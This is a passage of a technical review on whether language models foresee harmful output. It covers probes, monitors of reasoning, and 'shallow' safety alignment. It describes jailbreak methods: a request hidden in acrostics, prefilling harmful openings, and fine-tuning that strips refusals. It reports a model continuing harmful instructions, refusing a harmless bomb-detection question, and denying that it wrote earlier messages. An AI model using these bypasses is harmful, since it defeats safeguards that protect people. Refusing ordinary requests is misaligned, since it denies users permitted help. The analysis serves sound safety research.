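Nobody has to carry out the conversion explicitly during training. Blondel and colleagues show that if a model fits its example texts as well as any function could, its next-token probabilities already contain the right lookahead. They tested this by training a tiny scorer that used context from both directions and a tiny writer that used only earlier tokens. Both approached the same minimum loss at nearly the same rate. But they kept the vocabulary and texts small enough to sum over every sequence exactly, so they could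 not test what happens when lookahead requires much more computation.

A conference summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* goes further and describes a model that predicts the next word perfectly as acting as if it had planned its whole response. That claim depends largely on the prediction being perfect. The paper bounds the divergence between the ideal model and an imperfect one by twice the maximum answer length times the largest error in q. With errors of up to 0.01 and answers of up to 500 tokens, the bound is 10, which is loose enough to allow the two models to produce very different texts. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the next-word model has the harder task, since it must estimate the value of all possible continuations from the text so far. They leave the effect of private reasoning to future work.

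### What this means for ordinary harmful text

The theorem of Lin and colleagues is about the worst case as texts get longer without limit, so it does not establish that a false accusation or a missing safety check is hard to foresee in a 500-token answer. They do not know whether most easily checked sets of strings cause the same difficulty, and they connect this to open questions about how hard such problems are on average.

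Their experiments suggest that scoring whole texts helps a little on everyday text. They multiplied the probability an ordinary autoregressive model gave each text by a learned score for the whole text. Across three datasets and two kinds of network, these hybrids predicted held-out text slightly but significantly better than the autoregressive models alone. The gain may be small because everyday text seldom needs computationally heavy lookahead, or only because the scorers were hard to train. In pilot tests, models that used only a whole-text score did worse than the autoregressive ones.

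Sampling can detect a large risk even when the ending is computationally hard to predict. A language model is an efficient program, so anyone with access to it can continue a prefix many times and have a judge count the harmful endings. About 400 continuations are enough to estimate V to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, whatever the text is about. Sampling cannot detect very small probabilities, however. If a 300-variable formula has a single solution, random digits will satisfy it with a probability of about 5 × 10^−91, and 400 samples will almost certainly miss it. The estimate that V is close to 1 would be correct, but it would not help find the one acceptable text.

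Sampling continuations at every token takes a lot of computation, though. For a 500-token answer, 400 continuations from each position would come to about 50 million tokens. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes a method that needs less computation, in which the model uses a limited number of possible continuations to choose each token. The paper reports that this method did better on several tasks than ordinary models with more parameters. On some of those tasks, the improvement may have come from the extra computation rather than from the content of the continuations.

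Avoiding harm is usually easier than following the exact rule, because the operator can accept any harmless answer without preserving the original proportions among them, and a harmless answer is nearly always still possible. Pachet and Roy note that conditions on a fixed opening are easy to enforce, so an operator can make a model start with a warning without any lookahead. Requiring a warning anywhere in the response is only slightly harder, since the operator can block the token that ends the response until the warning has appeared.

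A judge could also prevent the false accusation by examining each candidate token just before the model writes it and blocking only the allegation. The model would then name the person with probability 0.5 instead of 0.474 and would never accuse anyone. The judge would have to identify the allegation as false and act before the token is written.

Full lookahead matters when a text can reach a point where no harmless ending exists, or none that the model could find. In the logic puzzle, for example, once the model has written 010, neither choice of the last digit satisfies the formula. Ordinary answers seldom reach such a point, because a model can usually stop, qualify what it has written or decline to go on.

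## What a model's internal state reveals before the harm is written

A rough estimate of V would often be enough for a model to avoid a harmful ending, provided that its hidden states contain the estimate early on and that the estimate affects the choice of the next token. Researchers have found good evidence of anticipation in some tasks and almost none in others.

### A word written letter by letter

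The clearest case of a model failing to anticipate a harmful output comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, how to make a bomb, but hid the word "bomb" in the initial letters of other words. Haiku wrote out the word and began to explain how to make one, then declined to give details at the start of the next sentence. When a user asked the same thing openly, Haiku refused from its first word.

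To trace the computation, the researchers trained a replacement for part of the network, built from 30 million features. A feature is a number that stays at zero on most text and rises on a particular kind, such as text about weapons. They then drew a graph of which features made a given token more likely. Since the replacement only approximates the model, they also turned features up or down in the original model to see whether the output changed as they expected from the graph.

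In the graph for the first word of the answer, separate groups of features each detected one initial and made outputs with that letter more likely, and their combined effect produced the word. The researchers found no point where the model combined the letters into a representation of the whole word before writing it, so there was nothing to connect with weapons or with refusing. Haiku's errors fit this account. It almost always got the first three letters right but had about a 10% chance of ending on a misspelling, which would be odd if it had already represented such a common word.

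After Haiku wrote the word, two features that seemed related to harmful requests became active, but only at about 30% and 10% of the highest levels they reached when the user asked openly. Haiku produced the next few words mostly by copying and following grammar. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it had represented a bomb and a request for instructions, but had not yet combined them into a request for instructions to make a bomb. That happened only when Haiku restated the request at the start of its explanation. Two features for making a bomb then reached roughly 80% of their level in the open request.

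To test this, the researchers activated one of the features for making a bomb on the word "bomb", at ten times the level it reached later in the answer. Features for harmful requests became active, and Haiku could refuse at once. Features that respond to the word more generally had much less effect, and the chance of an immediate refusal stayed at 6% or below at every strength they tried. The contrast supports their explanation, although the tenfold level is far above anything in the original answer.

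Even after restating the request, Haiku had only about a 5% chance of beginning a refusal. One word later, about 30% of continuations still avoided giving specifics, but once the model had named an ingredient, it nearly always finished the clause or sentence. This answer contains two failures. Haiku had not represented the harm at the first word, and a few words later it had, but it usually continued anyway.

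A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the opposite mistake. This time the user spelled the word out in separate letters, and Haiku refused, apparently more often than when asked openly. When the researchers changed the request to a harmless one, how to detect a bomb, Haiku still refused, saying it does not give advice about "creating" explosives, which the user had not asked for. According to the graph, the model had begun a refusal and had the topic of bombs available, so it completed the sentence with something about bombs that it would refuse to do. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, the sentence ended with "bomb detection", the actual request. The model's tendency to keep its sentence coherent had sustained a mistaken refusal, as it had sustained a harmful explanation in the earlier case.

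Anthropic presents the follow-up as preliminary and could not explain why the refusal began, because tracing it backwards led mostly to activity that the features do not account for. The method is also poorly suited to explaining absences, since a graph of active features cannot easily show why a refusal failed to start. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Their finding about the hidden word is convincing mainly because the misspellings and the intervention support the same conclusion as the graph.

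### Rhymes chosen a line ahead

Using the same tools on the same model, the researchers also found clear evidence that it anticipates later words. They asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

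These features affected what came next. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead and used different words to lead up to it. The same kind of intervention at other tokens did not change the ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green", and 70% of the resulting lines ended on the chosen word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan its rhymes or the method misses some of the plans.

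A network trained to predict the next token can therefore represent a word several tokens before writing it, and choose the words in between to suit it. But rhyme may be a favourable case, because the planned word helps to predict the words before it, so training rewards a model for representing it early. Knowing whether a finished answer will count as harmful may help much less in predicting the next few words.

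### Predictions from the request alone

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) used probes to test for anticipation on a much larger scale. In one example, the model is asked whether cells called osteoclasts deposit or resorb bone, and must explain before choosing. A reader can tell which option is coming once the explanation mentions bone resorption. They asked whether a probe could tell before the model wrote anything.

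Researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on each question and took the hidden state of the last input token at layer 18 of 32. A linear classifier used that state to predict which option the model would eventually choose. The researchers set a confidence threshold on separate examples, aiming for predictions that matched the model's choice 90% of the time. The model wrote its explanation as usual only when the classifier's confidence fell below the threshold. Across 27 datasets, including multiple-choice questions, product reviews and news topics, this reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

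That is impressive as a way to save computation, but weaker as evidence that the hidden state represents the model's future behavior. When a probe and a model both classify film reviews correctly, they will usually agree, even if the probe has found nothing about what the model will do. Ashok and May's own analysis gives some reason to suspect this, since the probes tended to match the model better on questions the model got right.

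The same problem affects their test of refusals. They gave the model a mix of requests and told it to refuse only the malicious ones. The probe was confident about more than 83% of the requests and over 90% accurate on those. But a probe that only detected malicious requests would also have done well. Their test of formatting is less open to this objection, since the topic of a trivia question is a poor guide to whether the model will fail to produce exactly three bullet points. The probes did better than chance there too. In a harder version that required structured data, they were at least 84% accurate when confident, though on one of three datasets they were never confident.

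The probes had two weaknesses that matter for harm. They did worse on requests that led to longer answers, and they were close to chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Ashok and May suggest that a probe cannot find knowledge the model lacks. If so, a probe will not predict a false accusation when the model has no information about whether the person committed the crime.

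Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, dealt with harmful answers directly and tried to separate the request from the response. Their system, SafeSwitch, has one probe for whether the request is unsafe and another for whether the model will comply. It multiplies the two probabilities:

p(harmful answer) = p(unsafe request) × p(compliance)

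In the deeper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that best separates safe from unsafe requests is nearly at right angles to the one that separates refused from answered requests. This suggests that recognising a harmful request and deciding to refuse it are largely separate computations, although both directions come from a two-dimensional projection of much larger states.

Before the model had written anything, the combined probes reached an F1 score above 85% when they used the last few layers. F1 balances the share of alarms that are correct against the share of harmful answers caught. A single probe that predicted harmful answers in one step scored at least four points lower.

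Without SafeSwitch, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 58% of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, one of the researchers' test sets. A probe that recognised every unsafe request and predicted that the model would answer all of them would catch every harmful answer, but only 58% of its alarms would be correct, for an F1 of about 74%. Adding safe requests would not change this score, since the probe would never flag them. If the requests behind the published 85% resembled SORRY-Bench, the probes must have detected something about compliance as well as the topic.

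The probes' errors show that a request's topic still affected their results. The probes raised false alarms on questions about historical events and about violent games and films. They also missed unsafe requests on subjects they did not treat as sensitive, such as religious promotion, and unsafe requests placed among safe ones.

### The first few tokens

Predictions improve once the model starts writing. With three tokens of the answer available, the SafeSwitch probes for Llama-3.1-8B passed 90%, and those for the other three models they tested passed 87%. The gain came from the compliance probe. The probe for unsafe requests became much worse at the later positions, so the system kept its earlier reading for that part. This division makes sense, because new tokens cannot change what the user asked but can reveal how the model is responding. (The signals can also strengthen as harmful text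 accumulates.)

In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to use the hidden states just after an answer's first token to predict whether the finished answer would be harmful. They collected answers to requests from five safety datasets, had three other language models judge each one, and kept only those on which all three agreed. Their system selects the numbers in each layer that best separate harmful from harmless outcomes, averages the ones that are correlated, and passes the results to a small network.

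For Llama-3.1-8B, ForeSight's F1 ranged from 64 to 79 and averaged 73. On the HarmEval dataset, it scored 78.5, while the best alternative, a general-purpose language model that predicted the outcome from the first ten tokens, scored 70.0. These figures appear to average the F1 for harmful answers and the F1 for harmless ones, so guessing would score about 50 or less.

The average for Qwen3-8B was higher, at 77, but some of it rests on very few harmful answers. The judges unanimously found only nine of this model's answers harmful in all of HarmEval. ForeSight's F1 of 83 on the test portion is what it would get if only one of 94 answers were harmful and it caught that one but raised one false alarm. Its score on another dataset, CatQA, is consistent with a test set containing three harmful answers, of which it caught one. The Llama results deserve more weight because that model gave 159 unanimously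 harmful answers on HarmEval alone.

The comparison with text is also less favourable to hidden states than it looks. One text baseline, a small RoBERTa classifier trained on the first ten tokens, got the same HarmEval scores as a rule that calls every answer harmless, so it seems to have learned nothing useful. The general-purpose models had instructions to predict "harmless" if the opening was too short or ambiguous, as many ten-token openings are. A stronger text classifier might have narrowed the gap.

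Wang and colleagues also report that their classifier did worse on the hidden state just before the first token, and conclude that the first token adds information. But they had trained the classifier on the later state and did not retrain it for the earlier one, so the drop may partly reflect that mismatch. The SafeSwitch result is better evidence for their conclusion. The benefit of a first token is unsurprising, since Claude's refusals very often begin with "I", and a probe that reads the state after such a token may be detecting little more than the start of a refusal.

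### Before the reasoning ends

A reasoning model's chain of thought gives a probe much more information. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used the hidden states over the request and the chain of thought to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. They tested seven models from three families. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

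Probes trained on each model's own answers, using the strongest signals from across the whole text, scored 93% to 97%. Three other language models were given the written chains of thought and asked for the same prediction, and the best of them scored between 75% and 88%, depending on the model under study. Probes that used only the last token's hidden state averaged 72% across all the training methods, against 92.5% for probes that used the strongest signals. The last-token score also changed by an average of 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1, from one token to the next.

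Hidden states were somewhat useful when the written reasoning was misleading. The chain of thought did not match the answer's harmfulness in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. When a harmful answer followed safe-looking reasoning, the probes caught it about 40% of the time, with false alarms on 5% of harmless cases.

The researchers trained some of the study's probes on existing texts, each placed in a template asking the model whether the text was harmful. The training data included no examples of what the model went on to write, yet the best of these probes predicted its final answers with AUROCs between 90% and 97%. So a probe can forecast harmful answers quite well by detecting harmful content in what the model has already read and written. Such forecasts are useful to an operator, but they do not require the model to represent its own future answer.

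### Topic, next word or future answer

In a fixed model, the text so far determines the hidden state, apart from tiny numerical differences. A probe therefore cannot have more information about the ending than the text and the model's weights together provide. If it outperforms a text classifier, it may be detecting a tendency of this particular model, or the relevant facts may just be easier to extract from the hidden state than from the text. To tell whether a probe is detecting the model's tendency or the topic of the request, researchers need requests for which the two predict different endings.

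Requests that a model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses can test whether a probe estimates the probability of harm. If the model gives a harmful answer to one such request with probability q, the hidden state at the end of the request is the same every time, so a probe there can do no better than output q, which is V before the first token. A convincing test would sample many answers to each request and check whether the probe's score rises with q among requests on the same topic. ForeSight labels each request from a single answer, so a chance refusal counts the same as a nearly certain one.

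Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi did the necessary sampling in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), but did not test probes on it. They gave 1,946 requests to four reasoning models, generated up to five chains of thought for each, and sampled five answers from each chain. For many requests, the answers varied considerably between chains but hardly at all within one, so the chain of thought largely determined an outcome that the request had left open.

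They then took requests with especially divided outcomes and regenerated the rest of the text from successive points in the reasoning. In a version of Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, the average compliance score over 15 continuations each was 0.98 after one opening sentence and 0.00 after another with nearly the same meaning. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became settled more gradually.

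The same approach can test a probe after the first token, since any difference between two answers to the same request must then come from that token. Wang and colleagues did something similar with 25 requests that had led to harmful answers, sampling new first tokens until ForeSight gave one a low risk score. They found such a token for 21 requests, and 17 of the final answers were safe. But some of these requests would probably have produced a safe answer on a second attempt anyway, and a comparison group with randomly chosen first tokens would have shown how many.

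A probe can also detect the words a model is about to write rather than the conclusion it will reach. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave the small model Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and asked it to reason in writing. They tested probes at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one but later chose it. A probe trained to predict the next candidate named was correct 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. One trained to predict the final answer was correct 22.1% of the time, close to its chance level of 18.6%. Accuracy on the final answer rose only when the model was about to write it, from chance 16 tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion to 86% one token before.

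The researchers added an artificial final-answer signal to the hidden states to check that their method could detect one. The probe's accuracy rose to 97.5% with the signal at full strength and to 31.7% at a tenth of that strength. This rules out a large signal of that kind in the original hidden states, but not a weaker one or one that the model encodes differently.

In another experiment by the same researchers, anticipation was much stronger. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions, its final answer was this time easier to read than the next option it would mention. The probe beat its baseline by 40 percentage points even before the model had mentioned any option by letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12% of the time, so it was tracking the model's own choice rather than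 solving the questions itself. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, and Han, Kim and Jeon could not determine which difference reversed the result.

Researchers studying harmfulness could use the same comparison. A probe should be able to predict when a model will refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one, because in those cases the topic suggests the opposite outcome. ForeSight sometimes fails a related test by flagging a safe answer to a sensitive request. Wang and colleagues list this as a common kind of false alarm and suggest that the early states may overemphasise the risk in the request.

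Testing on new data can also show what a probe has learned. When Wang and colleagues trained ForeSight on one dataset and tested it on the other four, its average F1 fell from 73 to 52 for Llama and from 77 to 63 for Qwen. The Llama score is close to what guessing would achieve. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues moved probes from one safety dataset to another, AUROC ranged from 87.5% for one model down to 30.7% for another, which means the second probe tended to rank harmless cases above harmful ones. These probes may have learned the subjects or style of their training requests as well as the model's tendency to answer harmfully.

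There is even less evidence for completed-output harms. The safety datasets in these studies consist mostly of requests that are plainly harmful or resemble harmful ones. None of the experiments tests whether a hidden state can be used to predict the last piece of a harmful combination after an innocent request, such as a security flaw that depends on two distant functions. The closest evidence is probably Ashok and May's discouraging near-chance result on wrong answers.

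### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe could pass all these tests even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, so *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) treats probe results alone as evidence only of when an outcome becomes predictable. The rhyme experiment also gives evidence that the model uses the information, because changing the planned word changed the line.

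The comparable evidence for harm is weaker. Wang and colleagues kept the first token fixed and shifted its hidden state in the direction that ForeSight associates with lower risk. The share of harmful answers fell from 79% to 70%. A shift in a random direction lowered it to 74%, so the learned direction reduced it by only about four points more than a random one. Shifting the state opposite to the learned direction raised the share slightly, to 81%.

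Changing the next word a model writes may not change its conclusion, so a claim about the conclusion has to be tested by measuring the conclusion. In an exploratory test, Han, Kim and Jeon replaced the hidden state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model then named the second candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer almost never changed.

SafeSwitch adds probes that read the model's internal state. When they predict a harmful answer, it switches on extra output weights trained to favour refusals. This cut compliance on SORRY-Bench from 58% to 7%. Leaving the extra weights on all the time cut compliance further, to 2%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. The probes' signal was therefore good enough to support selective refusal, even though the unmodified model had answered most of the harmful requests.

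The compliance probe may detect the tendency that makes the model answer. That tendency would predict a harmful answer because it helps cause one, even if the model did not represent what the finished answer will contain or that it will be harmful. The probe's predictions therefore do not show that the model foresaw the harm and ignored it.

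## Why safety training acts mainly on the first tokens

Safety training is supposed to make a model refuse when its hidden states signal harm. In the first models researchers examined closely, it did this mainly by changing the first few tokens of the answer. If those tokens didn't begin a refusal, the model continued much as it would have without the training.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) named this weakness shallow safety alignment. The paper compares small chat models from Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma families with their base models, which had gone through only the first, general stage of training. The models answered the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI set, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful.

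### Refusals that begin alike

The chat models' refusals nearly always began with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the Gemma model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then put phrases like these at the start of the base models' answers and let the models continue. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
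|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |

Base models haven't been trained to refuse, but they have learned from ordinary text, in which people who decline to do something rarely go on to do it. A base model that starts its response with a refusal therefore tends to keep refusing. A developer could make it look nearly as safe as a chat model by changing only the probabilities of its first few tokens.

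To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the researchers compared the next-token probabilities of each chat model and its base model. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is also the usual choice for the drift penalty D in preference training:

D_KL = Σ_v p_chat(v | x, y_<t) × log [p_chat(v | x, y_<t) / p_base(v | x, y_<t)]

The divergence is zero when both models give every token the same probability, and it grows when the chat model assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. With only two possible tokens, if the chat model gives one of them a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.05, the divergence is about 2.65. If those probabilities are instead 0.6 and 0.5, it is only about 0.02.

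Both models received the same harmful answers, written by a modified version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The measurement therefore shows how differently the chat model would continue a harmful answer it had already begun. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

That result alone does not isolate the effect of safety training, because chat training also changes a model's tone and formatting, and any two models may agree more on the next word when there is more text before it. But the chat models' behaviour also suggested that safety training acts mainly on the first tokens. The share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens from the beginning of a harmful answer.

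The safety training was also easy to undo. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, six weight updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The fine-tuning changed the probabilities of the first few tokens the most.

### Why training can stop at the opening

In the stage where a model learns from example responses, Qi and colleagues blame the examples. People who write a refusal refuse at once. It would be unnatural to write half of a set of harmful instructions and then decline to finish, so the examples contain nothing from which a model could learn to stop midway. (The same researchers later wrote such examples artificially and trained on them.)

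Reinforcement learning has a different gap because the model learns from its own answers. Once it almost always opens with a refusal, the reward almost never penalises what would have followed a harmful opening. If a model fails to refuse at once for only one harmful request in 1,000, then 10,000 training answers to such requests would include only about ten examples of how it continues without an initial refusal.

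Neither explanation covers preference training on fixed pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. This training lowers the probability of the harmful answer from beginning to end, so one might expect it to teach the model to avoid harmful continuations at every position.

### Confident tokens give little gradient

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation that covers this case too. They start from a property they call autoregressive consistency, which means that a base model becomes nearly certain how a text continues once it has read enough of it. Formally, for every answer y in the training data and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that for all t > t_c,

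p_base(y_{t+1} | x, y_≤t) > 1 − ε

The property has force only if t_c comes early, since any finite answer satisfies it trivially if t_c is at the end.

Training changes each weight according to the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would improve the training objective. To choose a token, the model computes a score z_v for every token v and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_v = exp z_v / Σ_u exp z_u. If the next token in the example is v, increasing its score raises log p_v at the rate 1 − p_v, so the model learns very little from a token it already expects. The rate is 0.95 when p_v is 0.05, but only 0.01 when p_v is 0.99.

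A refusal is improbable under a base model mainly because of its opening words. The model is unlikely to answer a harmful request with "I cannot", but after those words the rest of the refusal is fairly predictable.

Training also pushes down the probability of each token in the pair's harmful answer at the rate 1 − p_v. If the model gives the next harmful token a probability of 99%, the push against that token is only 0.01. This training is therefore weakest against the harmful continuations that the model is most likely to produce.

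Lyu and colleagues analyse direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. Their formula for its gradient contains another factor that favours the opening tokens. This factor multiplies the training signal for the whole pair of responses. It starts at one half and falls towards zero as the refusal's probability relative to the other response rises above its level in the base model. A large change in the first few tokens can produce much of that rise, which also reduces the training that every later token receives.

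The theorem itself rests on a bound. Let A be the table of rates at which each probability changes with each score. The squares of its entries add up to at most 1 − Σ_v p_v², which is less than 2ε if one token has a probability above 1 − ε. If the scores change with the model's weights θ at a rate of at most C, then for all t > t_c,

‖∇_θ p(· | x, y_≤t)‖ < C √(2ε)

When ε is 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.14 C. Lyu and colleagues then show, one training step at a time, that the later probabilities stay close to those of the base model if the learning rate is small enough for the number of steps. They assume that training succeeds on the opening tokens. Their bound on the combined gradient from all later tokens grows with the length of the answer, so hundreds of small contributions could still add up.

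The assumption is much stronger than the measurements support. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, assigned to each actual next token. For both kinds of answer, this probability rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. They call this a soft analogue of their assumption and reasonably point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where the same thing can be worded in many ways.

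However, the theorem is uninformative at that level. With ε at 0.5, the bound becomes C, which holds for any model because the squares in A never add up to more than 1. The simpler argument still partly applies. If the average probability is 0.5, the average rate 1 − p_v is also 0.5, about half the rate for a very unexpected opening token. This would make training act more on the opening, but it would not explain why later tokens hardly change.

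*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) provides some independent support for the idea that the important choices come early. Its method intervenes only where a model is uncertain about its next token. On HEx-PHI's harmful instructions, these points were mostly near the start of the answer, while on ordinary requests for help they were spread more evenly.

### Incomplete learning

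*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same pattern to incomplete training. The training signal weakens along the answer, so later tokens keep many of the base model's preferences. The paper gives two reasons for this. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their gradient. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the computation at early positions receives corrections from more tokens than the computation at late positions does.

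This differs from the explanation of Lyu and colleagues, in which training on a late token has little effect because the model already assigns it a high probability. A low-probability token near the end of an answer should therefore produce a strong gradient under their explanation but a weak one under that of Bach and colleagues. The measurements by Qi and colleagues fit both explanations. When they trained the Llama chat model on harmful answers, the opening tokens had the largest gradients and were also the least probable under the model.

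Bach and colleagues confirmed the decline on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence between its trained and base versions fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within the first 20 tokens. They also counted "base-favored tokens", which the base model gives a higher probability than the trained model does. On harmful requests with a supplied opening, the count fell from 45 at the first positions to 35 at later ones. On harmless requests, it fell from 30 to 25. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

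These counts are hard to read as a measure of incomplete learning, because probabilities add up to 1. Training cannot raise some tokens without lowering others, and every token it successfully suppresses counts as base-favoured. Bach and colleagues themselves attribute the high counts at early positions to competition between training and the base model's existing tendencies, and those at later positions to a lack of training. For these counts, they also compared base Llama 3.1 with trained Llama 3, which may add differences unrelated to safety.

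Their intervention is more informative. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated text, they lowered the score of each token the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This cut the success rate of attacks that supplied the first four tokens of a harmful answer from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than one or two points.

So the small difference that training had made at later positions was in a safe direction, and exaggerating it was enough to restore refusals. This supports the idea that training had begun a change there without completing it. But the intervention also raised the divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10, several times what ordinary training had produced even at the first token, so it went well beyond completing that change.

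### Harms that the request does not reveal

A refusal decision made before the first token can depend only on the request, because there is no prefix yet. At best, it reflects the prefix risk V at the start. This works for harms that are evident in the request.

Safety training that acts mainly on the first tokens is poorly suited to completed-output harms. In the earlier example of the false accusation, V starts at 0.05, so a model that refused at the first token would turn down 19 harmless biographies for every accusation it prevented. If the model answers instead, shallow safety training does little to stop it from writing the accusation later. The same problem arises with a program whose security flaw lies in two distant functions, because the request for the program may be ordinary.

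In practice, the model may base its decision to refuse on even less than the full request. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that when the training target is as simple as a standard refusal opening, the model tends to learn the simplest features that predict it. These include words such as "vulnerability" or "exploit", which also appear in harmless requests, and the formatting markers around the user's message. The argument relies partly on a simplified model of training, but it is consistent with Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal to explain how to detect a bomb. An innocent request that leads to a harmful combination may contain none of these words.

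Training need not be shallow for these harms, though. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, shows that when a model is trained on finished answers, the gradient at position t equals the average covariance between the prefix risk after token t and the gradient of that token's log-probability. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A position therefore receives a signal only if the choice of token there changes the risk of harm.

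Young measures this with "harm information", the average variance in V caused by the choice at each position. In the false accusation, the choice of whether to name the person moves V from 0.05 to either 0.10 or 0, a variance of 0.0025. After the name, the choice of whether to make the allegation moves V from 0.10 to either 1 or 0, a variance of 0.09. Only half of the answers name the person, so the allegation's harm information is 0.045, about 95% of the total.

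A plainly harmful request has the opposite profile. Suppose a model refuses it half the time, and V is 0.02 after a first token that begins a refusal and 0.98 after one that does not. The first token then carries about 92% of the harm information. On this analysis, safety training is shallow because developers train mostly on requests for which the first token nearly determines the outcome. Training on harms that arise late would place the training signal on later tokens. This is consistent with Blondel and colleagues' finding that rewards for whole answers can in principle correct the right token.

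Young also makes the stronger claim that positions beyond a "harm horizon" receive no gradient at all. This is strictly true only if the text up to that horizon determines whether the answer is harmful. A language model gives every token some probability, so even an answer that opens with a refusal could turn harmful. The weaker claim, that positions with little harm information can receive only a weak gradient, is more realistic.

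A late signal also requires the training answers to contain the harm and the judge to notice it. Young treats harm as a known function of the text, but a judge who cannot tell that an accusation is false will not penalise it. Rare harms may never appear in the training answers. If one biography in 100,000 contained a false accusation, there would be about a 90% chance that 10,000 training biographies contained none. A model may still avoid such errors because other training made it more accurate, rather than because it learned to refuse.

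### Whether newer models are still shallow

The original measurements come from models that are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. In June 2026, *Beyond Safe Data* described genuinely deep alignment as an open challenge. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models released up to December 2025. Supplying the opening of an answer (prefilling) made harmful output 3.4 times as common on average, while putting the same words in the request had much less effect. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but was slightly more susceptible to prefilling.

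Some recent models do depart from a supplied opening. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games, and inserted reasoning against their usual answer. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases.

That result complicates tests of shallow alignment. A model may resist inserted text partly because the text differs from what it would have written, so it might continue its own harmful text more readily. In transcripts of misaligned actions, Claude Opus 4.5 said 88% of the time, when asked, that it had not written the earlier messages. On the harmless questions, however, a model's ability to detect inserted text correlated only weakly (0.08) with how often it resisted that text, so recognition probably isn't the whole explanation.

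Training that uses a model's reasoning can affect more of the output. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that its method made the model diverge greatly from the starting model on safety-related requests, throughout both the reasoning and the final answer, but very little on general requests. The contrast suggests that the change is specific to safety, but does not by itself show that the model would stop partway through a harmful answer. As Young points out, a model uses the same weights at every position, so training aimed at the opening can also alter later tokens in ways unrelated to harm.

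*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes training a model to assess the user's intent and commit to a decision before it responds. The paper compares this model with one that used the same procedure but lacked the safety training. The divergence between them was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and gradually disappeared as they wrote the answer. Such training gives a model more room to examine the request, but the model still decides before the answer exists. The training therefore offers little protection against a false accusation or a missing check that arises in the answer itself.

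## Why models continue harmful text that they can recognise

To avoid writing a false accusation, a model has to act before the harm is in the text. Once it has written several paragraphs of harmful instructions, it no longer has to predict the harm, because its input already contains enough to recognise it. Many models continue anyway, and some of them classify the same text as harmful if someone stops them and asks.

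### Prefilling as a measurement

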